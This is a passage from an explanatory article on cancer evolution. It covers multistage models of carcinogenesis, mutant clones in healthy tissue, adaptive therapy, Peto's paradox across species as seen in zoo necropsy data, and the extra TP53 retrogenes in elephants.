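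Armitage and Doll cautioned that fewer than seven changes would produce the same curve if one of them became more likely with age. They also found it hard to believe that cancer has the same kind of cause as strokes and stomach ulcers, which also rise steeply with age. According to *Multistage carcinogenesis* (Weiss, 2004), they deliberately avoided claiming that the changes were mutations.

Half a century later, Calabrese and Shibata built a version of the model from measurable features of the bowel. The probability that a person gets colon cancer by a given age is

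*p* = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*d*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*Nm*</sup>

where

- *u* is the chance that one cell division produces one particular change that the cancer needs;
- *d* is the number of times a stem cell's line has divided since the person's life began;
- *k* is the number of changes needed;
- *N* is the number of stem cells in a crypt;
- *m* is the number of crypts, so *Nm* is the number of stem cells in the colon.

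Calabrese and Shibata set *u* at 3 in a million because a given gene has about a 1 in a million chance of mutating per division, and they assume that a mutation in any of three genes has the same effect. They take *k* as 6, *N* as 8 and *m* as 15 million, which makes 120 million stem cells. At one division every four days, a cell divides about 8,200 times in 90 years.

In the formula, the chance that one particular change has *not* happened after 8,200 divisions is (1 − 0.000003)<sup>8,200</sup>, or 0.9757, so the chance that it has happened is 0.0243. The chance that all six have happened in the same stem cell is 0.0243<sup>6</sup>, about 1 in 4.9 billion. With 120 million stem cells, the chance that at least one has all six is about 2.4 per cent. (The resemblance to 0.0243 is a coincidence.) Repeating the calculation for younger ages shows that this chance rises steeply with age.

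| Age | Divisions | Chance that a given stem cell has all six changes | Risk of colon cancer by that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4,100 | 1 in 300 billion | 0.04% |
| 60 | 5,480 | 1 in 53 billion | 0.2% |
| 75 | 6,850 | 1 in 14 billion | 0.8% |
| 90 | 8,200 | 1 in 4.9 billion | 2.4% |

When the risk is small, *p* is close to *Nm* × (*ud*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Doubling *d* therefore multiplies the risk by nearly 2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 64 when *k* is 6. Between the ages of 45 and 90 the exact increase is 61-fold. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, since no risk exceeds 100 per cent: another doubling, to an imaginary age of 180, gives 77 per cent. (The power here is *k* rather than *k* − 1 because *p* counts all the cancers up to a given age, whereas Armitage and Doll counted those of a single year.)

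Raising the error rate, *u*, by 10 per cent increases the risk about 1.8 times, and raising *d* by the same proportion has the same effect. The number of cells, *Nm*, matters much less, since doubling it only doubles a small risk. But a whale has so many more cells than a person that even this weaker effect ought to be very large.

Calabrese and Shibata use the equation to show that normal mutation rates can be high enough to produce a cancer within a lifetime. Some researchers have argued that they are too low, and Nowell observed that tumour cells are genetically unstable. A stem cell that divides every four days and mutates at the normal rate would have about 0.65 mutations per 100,000 DNA bases by age 70, and most bowel cancers do have fewer than one per 100,000. Normal rates can be enough because a person gets cancer as soon as one of 120 million stem cells collects all six changes,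 even though any given cell is extremely unlikely to do so. On Calabrese and Shibata's figures, only about five in 1.5 billion crypts produce a cancer in a hundred years. Instability may still speed up what happens after the cancer starts.

The fit doesn't show that six is the right number, because Calabrese and Shibata chose *k* and *N* to match the cancer statistics, and five changes with 40 stem cells per crypt and a lower *u* fit about as well. The equation also leaves out selection. It treats every change before the last as neutral, so a stem cell with five changes has no more descendants than one with none.

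An inherited disease suggests that this omission matters. People with familial adenomatous polyposis are born with one faulty copy of APC, which Calabrese and Shibata represent by reducing *k* to 5 and doubling *N* to 16. The equation then gives a risk of about 6 per cent by age 45, compared with 0.04 per cent for other people. But without surgery, most people with the disease have bowel cancer by that age. They also have hundreds or thousands of polyps, each of which multiplies the number of cells in which the next change can occur. Calabrese and Shibata warn that the equation does not readily apply once visible growths appear.

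### Healthy tissue is full of mutant clones

If driver mutations help cells to expand, clones that carry them should be present in people without tumours. Until recently nobody could look for these clones properly, because an ordinary DNA test on a piece of tissue misses mutations carried by only a small share of the cells. Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, solved this by cutting the tissue into very small pieces. They took 234 samples of normal eyelid skin, each between 0.8 and 4.7 square millimetres, from four people, and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each sample many times over.

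The skin carried as many mutations as many cancers do. To find which mutations helped their cells, researchers compare those that alter a protein with those that leave it unchanged. If a gene has far more protein-altering mutations than chance would produce, cells with those mutations must have multiplied more than others. By this test, 18 to 32 per cent of the skin cells carried a mutation that helped them multiply, and the genes with these mutations included most of the main drivers of a common skin cancer.

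Eyelids get a lot of sun, so skin might have been a special case. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) therefore studied 844 samples of the oesophagus from nine donors aged 20 to 75 in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*. *Mutations in normal tissues* reports that oesophageal cells had about a tenth as many mutations as skin cells, yet mutations in cancer genes were far more common. The number of mutant clones evidently depends on both how many mutations a tissue gets and how strongly it favours those clones. A recent review, *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, says that favoured clones cover less than 10 per cent of the oesophageal lining in people in their twenties and as much as 80 per cent in some people over 60.

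These studies had few donors. For the largest study so far, *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (2025), Lawson, Abascal and colleagues collected cheek swabs by post from 1,042 volunteers aged 21 to 91. They used a method that reads both strands of each DNA molecule and accepts a mutation only if the strands agree. It makes fewer than five errors per billion DNA bases, so it can detect a mutation in a single molecule. They found about 62,000 driver mutations in 46 genes under selection. An earlier analysis of more than 7,500 cancers found about 15,000 driver mutations.

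Lawson and colleagues found that 10 to 20 per cent of cheek cells in older volunteers carried a driver mutation, but almost all the mutant clones were tiny. The largest clone in each person's mouth grew slowly with age or stopped growing. Either a limit within the cells or pressure from their surroundings holds the clones back, and Lawson and colleagues consider this restraint a major barrier to cancer. In the blood, by contrast, both the largest mutant clone and the total increased almost exponentially with age.

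Nearly all of these clones are harmless, and some may be protective. Mutations in the gene NOTCH1 are the most common drivers in the mouth, where about 10 per cent of cells carry one in people aged 65 to 85. The share of head and neck cancers with these mutations is not much higher, at 16 per cent, so a NOTCH1 mutation seems to help a clone spread without making it much more likely to turn cancerous. By contrast, mutations in TP53, the gene for p53, occur in about 3 per cent of cheek cells but 69 per cent of these cancers. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023) found that in mice, losing the equivalent gene helped clones take over the normal gullet but impaired tumour growth.

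Changes to two of the genes needed to display protein fragments to T cells are common in head and neck cancers, but in the mouth data, cells with these changes had little or no advantage in healthy tissue. Avoiding detection by T cells probably becomes useful only later, once a lineage makes fragments that T cells would attack.

Selection among mutants occurs in germline cells as well as somatic cells. Slaughter (2026), in *Article Watch*, lists a 2025 study by Neville and colleagues that found extensive selection in the male germline. A mutation that helps a sperm-producing cell multiply can reach the next generation.

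### Does ageing change which mutants win?

The multistage model attributes the rise of cancer with age to time alone, because an older cell has had longer to collect its changes. James DeGregori, a cancer biologist at the University of Colorado, thinks the condition of the surrounding tissue matters more. His theory, *adaptive oncogenesis*, starts from the observation that stem cells are well suited to young, healthy tissue. Almost any mutation makes such a cell a worse competitor, so mutants rarely spread. When age, smoke or chronic inflammation alters the tissue, normal stem cells do less well, and a mutation that was useless or harmful in youth may give a cell an advantage.

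Growing a body from a single cell takes a huge number of divisions, and DeGregori estimates that a large share of a person's mutations, perhaps half in some tissues, has already occurred by adulthood. Yet most cancers arrive decades later. In mice, his group found that the same cancer-promoting mutations gave the precursors of certain immune cells a greater advantage in old animals than in young ones, so the difference came from the tissue. Reducing inflammation in old mice took much of this advantage away.

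Not all of the human data fit his account. Lawson and colleagues found that mutations in cheek cells build up at a steady rate of about 18 per cell per year. At that rate, most of an 80-year-old's mutations would have arisen after the age of 20. If ageing made selection stronger, the biggest clones in the mouth should also have grown faster in older people, and they didn't. Blood is a better candidate for this effect, but the near-exponential growth of its clones is not conclusive evidence, because a clone with a constant advantage also grows exponentially.

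There is better evidence for the general claim that surroundings determine which mutants spread. Smokers had more NOTCH1 clones than their extra mutations could explain, which suggests that smoke also helps existing mutants spread. By contrast, heavy drinking added many mutations but fewer driver mutations than expected, because most of the damage fell in DNA that does not code for protein. These are correlations, and Lawson and colleagues say that further studies must confirm the effect of smoking on selection. Still, two people with equal numbers of mutations can evidently have quite different numbers of dangerous clones.

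Cancer statistics alone cannot show how much of the rise in cancer with age is due to mutation and how much to selection. Armitage and Doll had already noted that a sixth-power curve could come from fewer changes if one of them became more likely with age. Stronger selection in older tissue would have that effect, because it produces bigger clones, which contain more cells that could acquire the next change. DeGregori is probably right that mutation supply is not the whole explanation, but it is much less certain that ageing itself strengthens selection in most human tissues.

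### Treatment as a source of selection

Treatment changes a tumour's surroundings more abruptly than ageing does. Nowell warned in 1976 that even a therapy designed for one patient's tumour might fail because a resistant lineage emerged. Resistance remains a main reason advanced cancers kill people.

A tumour of one cubic centimetre contains about a billion cells. Suppose one cell in a million resists a certain drug. A treatment that kills every other cell leaves a thousand survivors, far too few to show on a scan. After 20 doublings the tumour is back to its original size, and the drug no longer works. While the sensitive cells were alive, they took up most of the space and nutrients, and killing them leaves both to the resistant cells. Oncologists call this *competitive release*. It can happen even if the drug didn't cause the resistance, although some drugs do that as well.

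One response to drug resistance is to use several treatments at once. Hanahan (2026) similarly suggests attacking several hallmarks together. If resistance to each of two drugs occurs independently in one cell in a million, a tumour of a billion cells has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a cell that resists both. But resistance may not be independent, because a single change, such as a pump that expels many kinds of drug, can protect a cell against both.

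The radiologist Robert Gatenby developed *adaptive therapy*, which is used when a cure is out of reach. Doctors give enough of a drug to shrink the tumour, then pause while many sensitive cells are still alive. These cells grow back and crowd the resistant ones, and treatment resumes when the tumour reaches a set size. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, list the conditions for this to work. Resistant cells must already exist, in a form that even the highest tolerable dose cannot eliminate. They must compete with the sensitive cells, and preferably grow more slowly than them when there is no drug. The drug also must not push sensitive cells into a lasting tolerant state. If these conditions do not hold, pausing treatment may only give the tumour time to grow.

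The best-known results come from a pilot trial in men with advanced prostate cancer, which doctors can track with a blood test. *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution* reports that adaptive therapy delayed the cancer's progression by a median of more than ten months and used 53 per cent less of the drug. The trial was small and did not randomly assign patients to treatments, so the men who received adaptive therapy may have differed from the other patients in other ways.

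Pausing treatment is not enough by itself. Earlier prostate trials gave hormone treatment on and off on a fixed timetable, and *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* describes little or no difference in how the cancers progressed. Supporters of adaptive therapy reply that these trials used the same timetable for every patient, however the tumour responded. That is a fair point, but it makes a randomised trial of adaptive therapy more necessary.

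Related approaches have given encouraging results in bowel cancer. Wu and colleagues describe a trial called IMPROVE, in which planned breaks during the first course of treatment appeared to lengthen survival and reduced side effects, particularly for tumours on the left side of the bowel. In another trial, CHRONOS, doctors looked for tumour DNA in the blood of patients whose cancer had become resistant. In some patients, the resistant clones had dwindled during a break, and the same type of drug then worked again. This is what one would expect if resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent.

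A prostate cancer trial reported in May 2026 tested a simpler kind of pause. According to CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026), 78 men who had responded unusually well to hormone treatment stopped taking it, and 45 of them were still off treatment 18 months later. The trial did not adjust doses to keep resistant cells in check.

The direct test is ANZadapt, which randomly assigns men with advanced prostate cancer to adaptive or continuous hormone tablets. Its planned size is 168 people, half of them in Australia and New Zealand (Icon Cancer Centre, *ANZadapt*). ANZUP, which runs the trial, lists it as in follow-up (*ANZadapt*), and no results have appeared yet. Two melanoma trials are also under way, both using tumour DNA in the blood to decide when to pause treatment.

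## Do bigger and longer-lived animals get more cancer?

If every cell has a small chance of starting a cancer, an animal with more cells should get more cancer, and one that also lives longer should get much more. Biologists have found that this prediction works well among members of one species and partly among the tissues of one body. It fails by a huge margin among different species, although biologists disagree about how to describe the failure.

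### Tall people and large dogs

Within a species, age affects cancer risk much more than size does, as the sixth-power curve from death certificates showed. But size also has an effect. Jane Green and others, who followed more than a million British women, reported in 2011 that each extra 10 centimetres of height was associated with about 16 per cent more cancer.

In 2018 the evolutionary biologist Leonard Nunney tested whether taller people get more cancer because they have more cells. Ten centimetres is about 6 per cent of a woman's height, and adult weight rises roughly with the square of height. A woman ten centimetres taller than another therefore has about 13 per cent more cells, so her cancer risk should be about 13 per cent higher. For men the expected increase is 11 per cent. Nunney pooled several large surveys and found increases of 12 per cent for women and 9 per cent for men.

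That is a close match, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Tall people may also have higher levels of growth factors that make cells divide faster. The risk of melanoma, a skin cancer, rises with height more than cell number alone would predict, which suggests that another factor is involved in at least that cancer.

Dogs vary in size far more than people do. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* lists cancer as the cause of 27 per cent of deaths in Yorkshire terriers, 33 per cent in beagles, 31 per cent in Labradors and 45 per cent in Rottweilers. Large dogs die several years younger than small ones, so they have less time to develop cancer. This may partly explain why the increase looks small when a Rottweiler weighs perhaps 15 times as much as a Yorkshire terrier. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that cancer is the only studied cause of death whose rate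 rises with a breed's weight. A multistage model in which a dog's cell needs four driver mutations to become cancerous can account for the rise.

### Tissues whose stem cells divide more often

In 2015 the mathematician Cristian Tomasetti and the cancer geneticist Bert Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer. For each one, they estimated the total number of stem-cell divisions in the tissue over a lifetime and compared it with an American's lifetime risk of that cancer. On logarithmic scales the correlation was about 0.8, so stem-cell divisions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in risk between tissues. Derényi and Szöllősi found in the same data that a hundredfold increase in divisions goes with only about a tenfold increase in cancer.

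The correlation among tissues doesn't show that two-thirds of cancers are bad luck, though many newspapers reported that they are. If a pollutant multiplied everyone's risk of every cancer by ten, the correlation would be just as strong, but removing the pollutant would prevent nine cancers out of ten. In 2016 Song Wu and others at Stony Brook University argued that outside causes, such as smoke, sunlight and infections, account for 70 to 90 per cent of the risk of most common cancers.

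Tomasetti, Lu Li and Vogelstein replied in 2017 with cancer records from 69 countries, and the correlation was much the same in all of them. They estimated that copying errors produce about two-thirds of the *mutations* in human cancers. Outside causes could still be involved in most *cases*, because a single cancer can need several mutations. A smoker's lung cancer might need three, two from copying errors and one from smoke, and without the smoke the person would not have had that cancer.

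Noble, Kaltz and Hochberg reanalysed the 2015 data in *Peto's paradox and human cancers* and found that the number of stem cells and their rate of division each had a separate effect on risk. But once they set aside cancers with a known special cause, such as smoking or an inherited disease, the lifetime risk levelled off at around 1 per cent per tissue, however often the stem cells divided. They suggest that natural selection has given better protection to the tissues whose stem cells divide most. If so, Peto's paradox, which biologists usually look for among species, also occurs among the tissues of a single human body.

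### What Peto noticed

The English statistician Richard Peto came to the question through experiments in the 1970s, in which he and his colleagues treated mice for many months with benzpyrene, a chemical that causes mutations. A mouse's chance of cancer depended on how long the exposure had lasted (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*). Time also matters in people, but the mice developed tumours within months instead of decades.

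In 1977 Peto added body size to the problem. A person has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, yet people do not get vastly more cancer than mice. Peto presumed that the answer involved "some concomitant of our evolved ability to grow big", as quoted in *Resolving Peto's paradox* (Nunney, 2020). *Peto's paradox* is the observation that cancer does not rise across species nearly as fast as cell number and lifespan would predict. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) quotes Peto's remark that the name could have been "Doll's dilemma" or "Cairns' conundrum", because Richard Doll and John Cairns had both stressed the problem.

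Calabrese and Shibata's equation for colon cancer shows how large the discrepancy is. Suppose an animal the size of a large whale has 1,000 times as many colon stem cells as a person, that these cells divide and mutate at the human rate, and that a cancer still needs six changes.

| Age | Risk of colon cancer in a person | Risk with 1,000 times as many stem cells |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.04% | 33% |
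| 60 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 75 | 0.8% | 99.98% |
| 90 | 2.4% | Nearly 100% |

By age 90, the average animal of this kind would have had about 25 separate colon cancers. Its chance of having had none would be about one in 50 billion, and the calculation covers only the colon.

A longer life makes the discrepancy worse. Lynch gives a simplified version of the multistage model in which risk is proportional to

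*D* × *t*<sup>6</sup>,

where *D* is the maximum body size of a species and *t* its maximum lifespan. On this formula, a person's risk should be 1,000 × 30<sup>6</sup> times a mouse's, or about 700 billion times. Elephants and their small relatives the rock hyraxes are a less extreme pair. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax and lives about three times as long, so its risk should be more than a million times higher. Lynch puts the actual share with cancer at about 4.5 per cent in both.

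The paradox also applies to small animals, which get far more cancer than they would if their cells had the same cancer risk as human cells. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* puts a cat's expected risk at less than a thousandth of a person's, and a horse's at about 13 times a person's. It lists yearly rates of 412 cancers per 100,000 cats, 476 per 100,000 people and 41 per 100,000 horses. Rates for pets and farm animals depend partly on how often owners ask a vet to look for cancer, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the expected order.

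### Counting tumours in zoo animals

Peto had little data on animals, but zoos can now supply it because vets examine most animals that die there and usually know their ages. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used records of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species. The records for 11,840 of them included findings from a *necropsy* (a post-mortem examination of an animal). Vincze and colleagues counted a cancer only if the pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death.

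Researchers also had to account for how closely species are related. If four closely related species all have little cancer, they may have inherited their resistance from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than four. All the recent studies use statistical methods that correct for this.

The share of deaths caused by cancer ranged from zero in 47 of the species to 57 per cent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Weight explained less than 1 per cent of this variation. With life expectancy held constant, Vincze and colleagues' model predicts a 3.8 per cent risk of dying of cancer for a one-kilogram mammal and 2.9 per cent for a one-tonne mammal, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doubling life expectancy from 16 to 32 years raised the risk from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent, which could also be due to chance. In a multistage model with six changes,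 the same doubling would raise the risk to more than 80 per cent.

Diet predicted cancer better than size did. Mammals that often eat other mammals had the most cancer, perhaps because they catch cancer-causing viruses from their prey. The group that includes cattle, deer and antelopes had the least, although many of its members are large. Pathologists found no cancer in 196 blackbuck, a kind of antelope.

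Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, collected 16,049 necropsy records from 99 zoos and similar institutions. The records covered 292 species, including mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, with at least 20 necropsies per species. They counted both fatal and non-fatal tumours, and separated malignant tumours (cancers) from benign ones, which do not invade other tissue.

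The share of animals with a tumour of any kind rose by 2.1 percentage points with each tenfold increase in body mass. For malignant tumours the rise was only 0.65 points, which could have been chance. The final version of the study, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), reports that malignancy rose detectably with mass only after correcting for length of pregnancy. Species with long pregnancies tend to be large but get fewer cancers, so the two effects partly mask each other. For scale, AACR's *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time* gives the median share of animals with a malignant tumour as 3.2 per cent across all the species and 7 per cent among mammals.

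Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reanalysed the same tumour records. They had body sizes for 263 species (90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians). Earlier studies had mostly compared tumour percentages across species. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of tumours, with the number of necropsies as one of the predictors. They argue that percentages from variable data make the effect of body size look smaller than it is.

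They found that malignant tumours became more common with size in all four groups. In birds and mammals, the expected number of malignancies was proportional to

(body mass)<sup>0.126</sup>.

A tenfold increase in mass therefore goes with about 34 per cent more cancer, and a thousandfold increase with about 2.4 times as much. Because the exponent is uncertain, the second figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.6. For amphibians and reptiles, Butler and colleagues used body length instead of mass. If mass rises with the cube of length, a thousandfold increase in mass goes with about 2.5 times as much cancer in these animals. They left out 11 species with extreme results, but including them made little difference. In the smaller set of species with known lifespans, a longer life had no clear effect.

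A second analysis, *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025), found that benign and malignant tumours were both more common in birds and mammals with greater body mass. It used the same tumour records as the first analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Does a small rise remove the paradox?

Butler and colleagues concluded that Peto's paradox is false. They took it to mean that cancer has no association with body size across species, so any reliable increase in cancer with size was enough to refute it.

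Critics of Butler and colleagues define Peto's paradox differently. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply that Peto never claimed there was no association at all. He predicted that risk should rise in line with an animal's number of cells and its lifespan, and noticed that it does not. In *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, Simons (2025) makes the same point using Butler and colleagues' own results, in which the share of animals with cancer rises only from roughly 2.5 to 7 per cent over about a 3,000-fold range of body mass.

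If every cell in the heaviest animals were as likely to start a cancer as a cell in the lightest, nearly all the heaviest animals would have cancer. For only 7 per cent to have it, each of their cells must be about 1,000 times less likely to start one than a cell in the lightest. The table compares several predictions and findings for an animal 1,000 times as heavy as another, assuming that it has 1,000 times as many cells and that the risk is small to begin with.

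| Basis of the estimate | Cancer in the heavier animal, relative to the lighter one |
|---|---|
| Every cell has the same risk | 1,000 times |
| Cancer rises with cell number as it does with stem-cell divisions among human tissues | About 32 times |
| Butler and colleagues, malignant tumours in birds and mammals | 2.4 times |
| Vincze and colleagues, deaths from cancer in mammals | 0.75 times (could be chance) |

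The two sides can agree about the data. Larger species probably get a little more cancer, but they get far less than their cell numbers would predict. Butler and colleagues say nearly as much when they write that improved control of cell growth lets species grow larger "without experiencing the anticipated cancer burden". Lynch similarly concludes in a commentary that the paradox is false in a strict sense but true in a looser one.

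The critics have the better definition, because Peto's comparison of mice and people was about the size of the difference. But the stricter definition predates Butler and colleagues. Vincze and colleagues had described the paradox as an apparent lack of association, and in 2023 Compton and colleagues called their own small increase "contrary to Peto's Paradox". Biologists had also used the phrase loosely for years, which weakens their complaint about a literal test of it.

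Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, had already objected to the word "paradox" for another reason. Animals could become large and long-lived only because they resisted cancer, so it isn't surprising that the large, long-lived animals alive today resist it. This explains why we see no whales with a human's cancer risk per cell, but not how whales keep their risk lower.

The rest of the dispute is about evolutionary history. Butler and colleagues estimated how quickly body size had changed along the line of ancestors leading to each species. Birds and mammals with a history of fast change had less cancer than others of their size. In the Asian elephant, this history was associated with a 56 per cent reduction in expected malignancy. Butler and colleagues infer that better defences evolved along with large bodies. Compton and colleagues objected in their 2025 letter that the measure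 does not distinguish growth from shrinkage, so a lineage that shrank quickly scores as highly as one that grew quickly. A shrinking species might have little cancer because it inherited defences from larger ancestors, while a growing one might have a lot because it had not yet evolved the defences its new size required.

In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (February 2026), Compton, Boddy and colleagues called Butler and colleagues' statistical model deeply flawed. They said it lets body size add a fixed number of cancers to a species' count, however many animals the pathologists examined. This seems to be a misreading, because Butler and colleagues used an ordinary Poisson regression, in which each predictor multiplies the expected number of cancers instead of adding to it.

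Compton and colleagues' other criticism is more serious. When they reanalysed the data with their own method, the link between malignancy and the speed of size change disappeared. A result that depends on the choice of method is weak evidence that defences evolved with size. But they did not retest body mass itself in their letter, so their criticism does not affect the finding that cancer rises slightly with size. *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies*, a review from August 2026, still treats the paradox as a central idea in the field and states that cancer does not rise in proportion to size.

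### How much can zoo records settle?

Many of the species in these studies have only 20 to 40 necropsies, so their cancer percentages are rough. If 5 per cent of a species have cancer, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 necropsies will find none. Even if the true figure is 14 per cent, the chance of finding none is about 5 per cent.

*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed seven existing datasets using a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single best estimate. Malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals and amphibians, but the analysis detected no such increase in birds or reptiles. In Vincze and colleagues' mammal data, deaths from cancer fell slightly as body mass increased.

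Dujon and colleagues then kept each species' percentage of tumours the same but randomly swapped the numbers of necropsies among species, 50 times for each dataset. A solid result should remain statistically significant after most of these swaps. The rise in malignancy among mammals did so in 42 of the 50 trials. Among birds, the rise was significant in only 8 trials with one dataset and 12 with another. The fall in cancer deaths among mammals remained significant in 45 trials with one measure of mortality and 30 with another. In amphibians the rise was always significant, but its size varied so much that the estimate is of little use.

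Larger animals could have more tumours but fewer deaths from cancer. A tumour of a given size is a smaller burden for an elephant than for a mouse, and zoos may take better care of elephants. Old animals may also have tumours that would never have killed them. Zoo records often miss leukaemia and early cancers, and the studies combine many types of cancer that may be related to body size in different ways.

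Captivity is another problem. Zoo animals eat unfamiliar food, get little exercise and sometimes receive contraceptive hormones that may cause cancer. They are also safe from predators and hunger, which in the wild would kill many of them before a cancer could. Wensink points out that lifetime cancer risk always depends on what else might kill an animal first. But Compton and colleagues found that, except among amphibians, most of the animals with tumours had died before reaching their species' average lifespan, so unnaturally long lives in zoos don't explain most of the tumours.

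Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved. They argue that a proper test would compare the cancer in each species with a prediction based on that species' number of cells, cell divisions, mutation rate and required driver mutations. Biologists lack most of these figures. The numbers in the table above depend on simpler assumptions, and a better model might well predict less than a thousandfold rise, for example because a large animal's cells may divide less often.

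Despite this uncertainty, the zoo records are good evidence that large species have much less cancer per cell, though poor evidence about the exact slope. Butler and colleagues found a rise in cancer of about 2.4-fold for a thousandfold difference in mass, and biases in diet, care or sampling could plausibly create or hide an effect of that size. The shortfall from the simple prediction is several hundredfold. Zoos could produce that by accident only if they overlooked cancer in nearly all of their large animals, whose deaths attract the most attention.

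The data contain almost nothing about the largest animals. The heaviest mammal in Compton and colleagues' data weighed about three tonnes, whereas a blue whale can weigh well over 100 tonnes. Nobody has necropsied enough great whales to calculate their cancer rate. The best evidence that they resist cancer is their survival. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, which would be practically impossible if their cells turned cancerous as readily as human cells do.

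## How did large and long-lived animals keep cancer in check?

Fairly small changes can make a cell 1,000 times less likely to start a cancer, because it has to collect several mutations first.

For *Nm* stem cells, *d* divisions, an error rate of *u* and *k* required changes, Calabrese and Shibata's equation gives a risk of colon cancer close to *Nm* × (*ud*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *k* is 6, an error rate lower by a factor of

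1,000<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 3.2

offsets a thousandfold increase in cells. A higher *k* would also work. On their figures, a stem cell has a 0.0243 chance of acquiring any particular change by age 90, so each extra change that a cancer needs makes it about 41 times rarer. Two extra changes make it about 1,700 times rarer. A single new tumour-suppressor gene could provide both, since a cell must lose both copies of it.

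A longer life is harder to offset than a larger body, because *d* is raised to the same power as *u*. If an animal lives 30 times as long and its cells divide just as often, its error rate must be 30 times lower, whatever the value of *k*.

Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, applied a similar formula to elephants. About 60 million years ago, their ancestor was probably the size of a rock hyrax, which weighs three kilograms and stops breeding at about age 11. An African elephant weighs nearly four tonnes and breeds until about age 65. Nunney assumed that the ancestor had a 0.1 per cent risk of each of three cancers, and calculated what would keep the risk at that level in elephants. The table also shows how much of the reduction in mutation rate is due to larger size and how much to a longer breeding life.

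| Cancer | Changes needed in the ancestor | Reduction in mutation rate for size | Reduction for longer life | Total reduction | Extra changes that would do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 4 | 6.0 times | 5.9 times | 36 times | 3.6 |
| Oesophagus | 3 | 11 times | 5.9 times | 65 times | 2.2 |
| Liver | 2 | 37 times | 5.9 times | 217 times | 1.1 |

Body size matters most for cancers that need few changes. Nunney considers a 217-fold drop in the mutation rate implausible, but one or two additional tumour suppressors would be enough for all three cancers. Cells in large animals may also divide more slowly, which would help but not solve the problem. Even on the most generous assumption about how slowly they divide, the bowel would still need a 12-fold reduction in the mutation rate or 1.5 extra changes.

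### Elephant cells die readily

Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, found that African elephants inherit at least 20 copies of TP53, the gene for p53, from each parent, whereas humans inherit one from each. They estimated that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people.

The researchers then damaged the DNA of white blood cells from eight elephants, 11 healthy people and ten people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome (The ASCO Post's *Multiple copies of TP53 tumor suppressor gene*). People with the syndrome are born with only one working copy of TP53 and have a very high risk of cancer. The elephant cells self-destructed at twice the rate of cells from healthy people and five times the rate of cells from people with the syndrome (University of Utah Health's *Why elephants rarely get cancer*,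 2015). Cell death therefore rose with the number of TP53 copies, but having 20 times as many copies as healthy people only doubled it. Either most of the extra copies do little, or each additional copy adds less than the one before.

Elephants differ from people in many other genes too, so this comparison could not show that the extra copies were responsible. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016) tested the copies more directly in *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size*. They first found that elephant cells generally died at lower doses of DNA-damaging drugs than cells from hyraxes, aardvarks and armadillos. Silencing the extra copies in elephant cells weakened the p53 response to damage. Adding one of the copies to mouse cells made that response much stronger, although cell death rose only modestly.

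The extra copies are *retrogenes*, which descend from an RNA message that a cell turned back into DNA and inserted elsewhere in its genome. They make at most a shortened protein that lacks the parts p53 uses to switch on other genes. Sulak and colleagues found that one such protein binds to normal p53. They suggest that this binding keeps p53 molecules from forming the groups of four that MDM2 marks for destruction, which would leave the cell with a reserve of p53 for when it is damaged.

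Sulak and colleagues also traced the history of the copies, partly with DNA from extinct animals. The first retrogene appeared about 64 million years ago, and the number began to rise rapidly after about 40 million years ago, as the elephant's ancestors grew larger. Mastodons had between three and eight retrogenes, mammoths had about 14, and African elephants now have 19. The defence seems to have increased along with body size.

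Nunney disputes that interpretation. A normal elephant p53 protein has 390 amino acids, but the retrogene was already limited to 157 before it began to multiply, and 14 of the 19 copies now stop at 88 or fewer. He found no compelling evidence that natural selection had shaped those 88 amino acids. A steady duplication rate of about one in a million per generation, with chance alone determining which duplicates spread, could produce the number of copies elephants have. The match between copy number and body size would then be a coincidence, arising because both increased over time.

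Nunney accepts that elephant cells are unusually sensitive to DNA damage and that one or a few of the retrogenes may help. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, a later paper, supports a role for at least one. It reports that the retrogene's protein can trigger cell death without switching on other genes, though this does not explain why elephants have 19 retrogenes.

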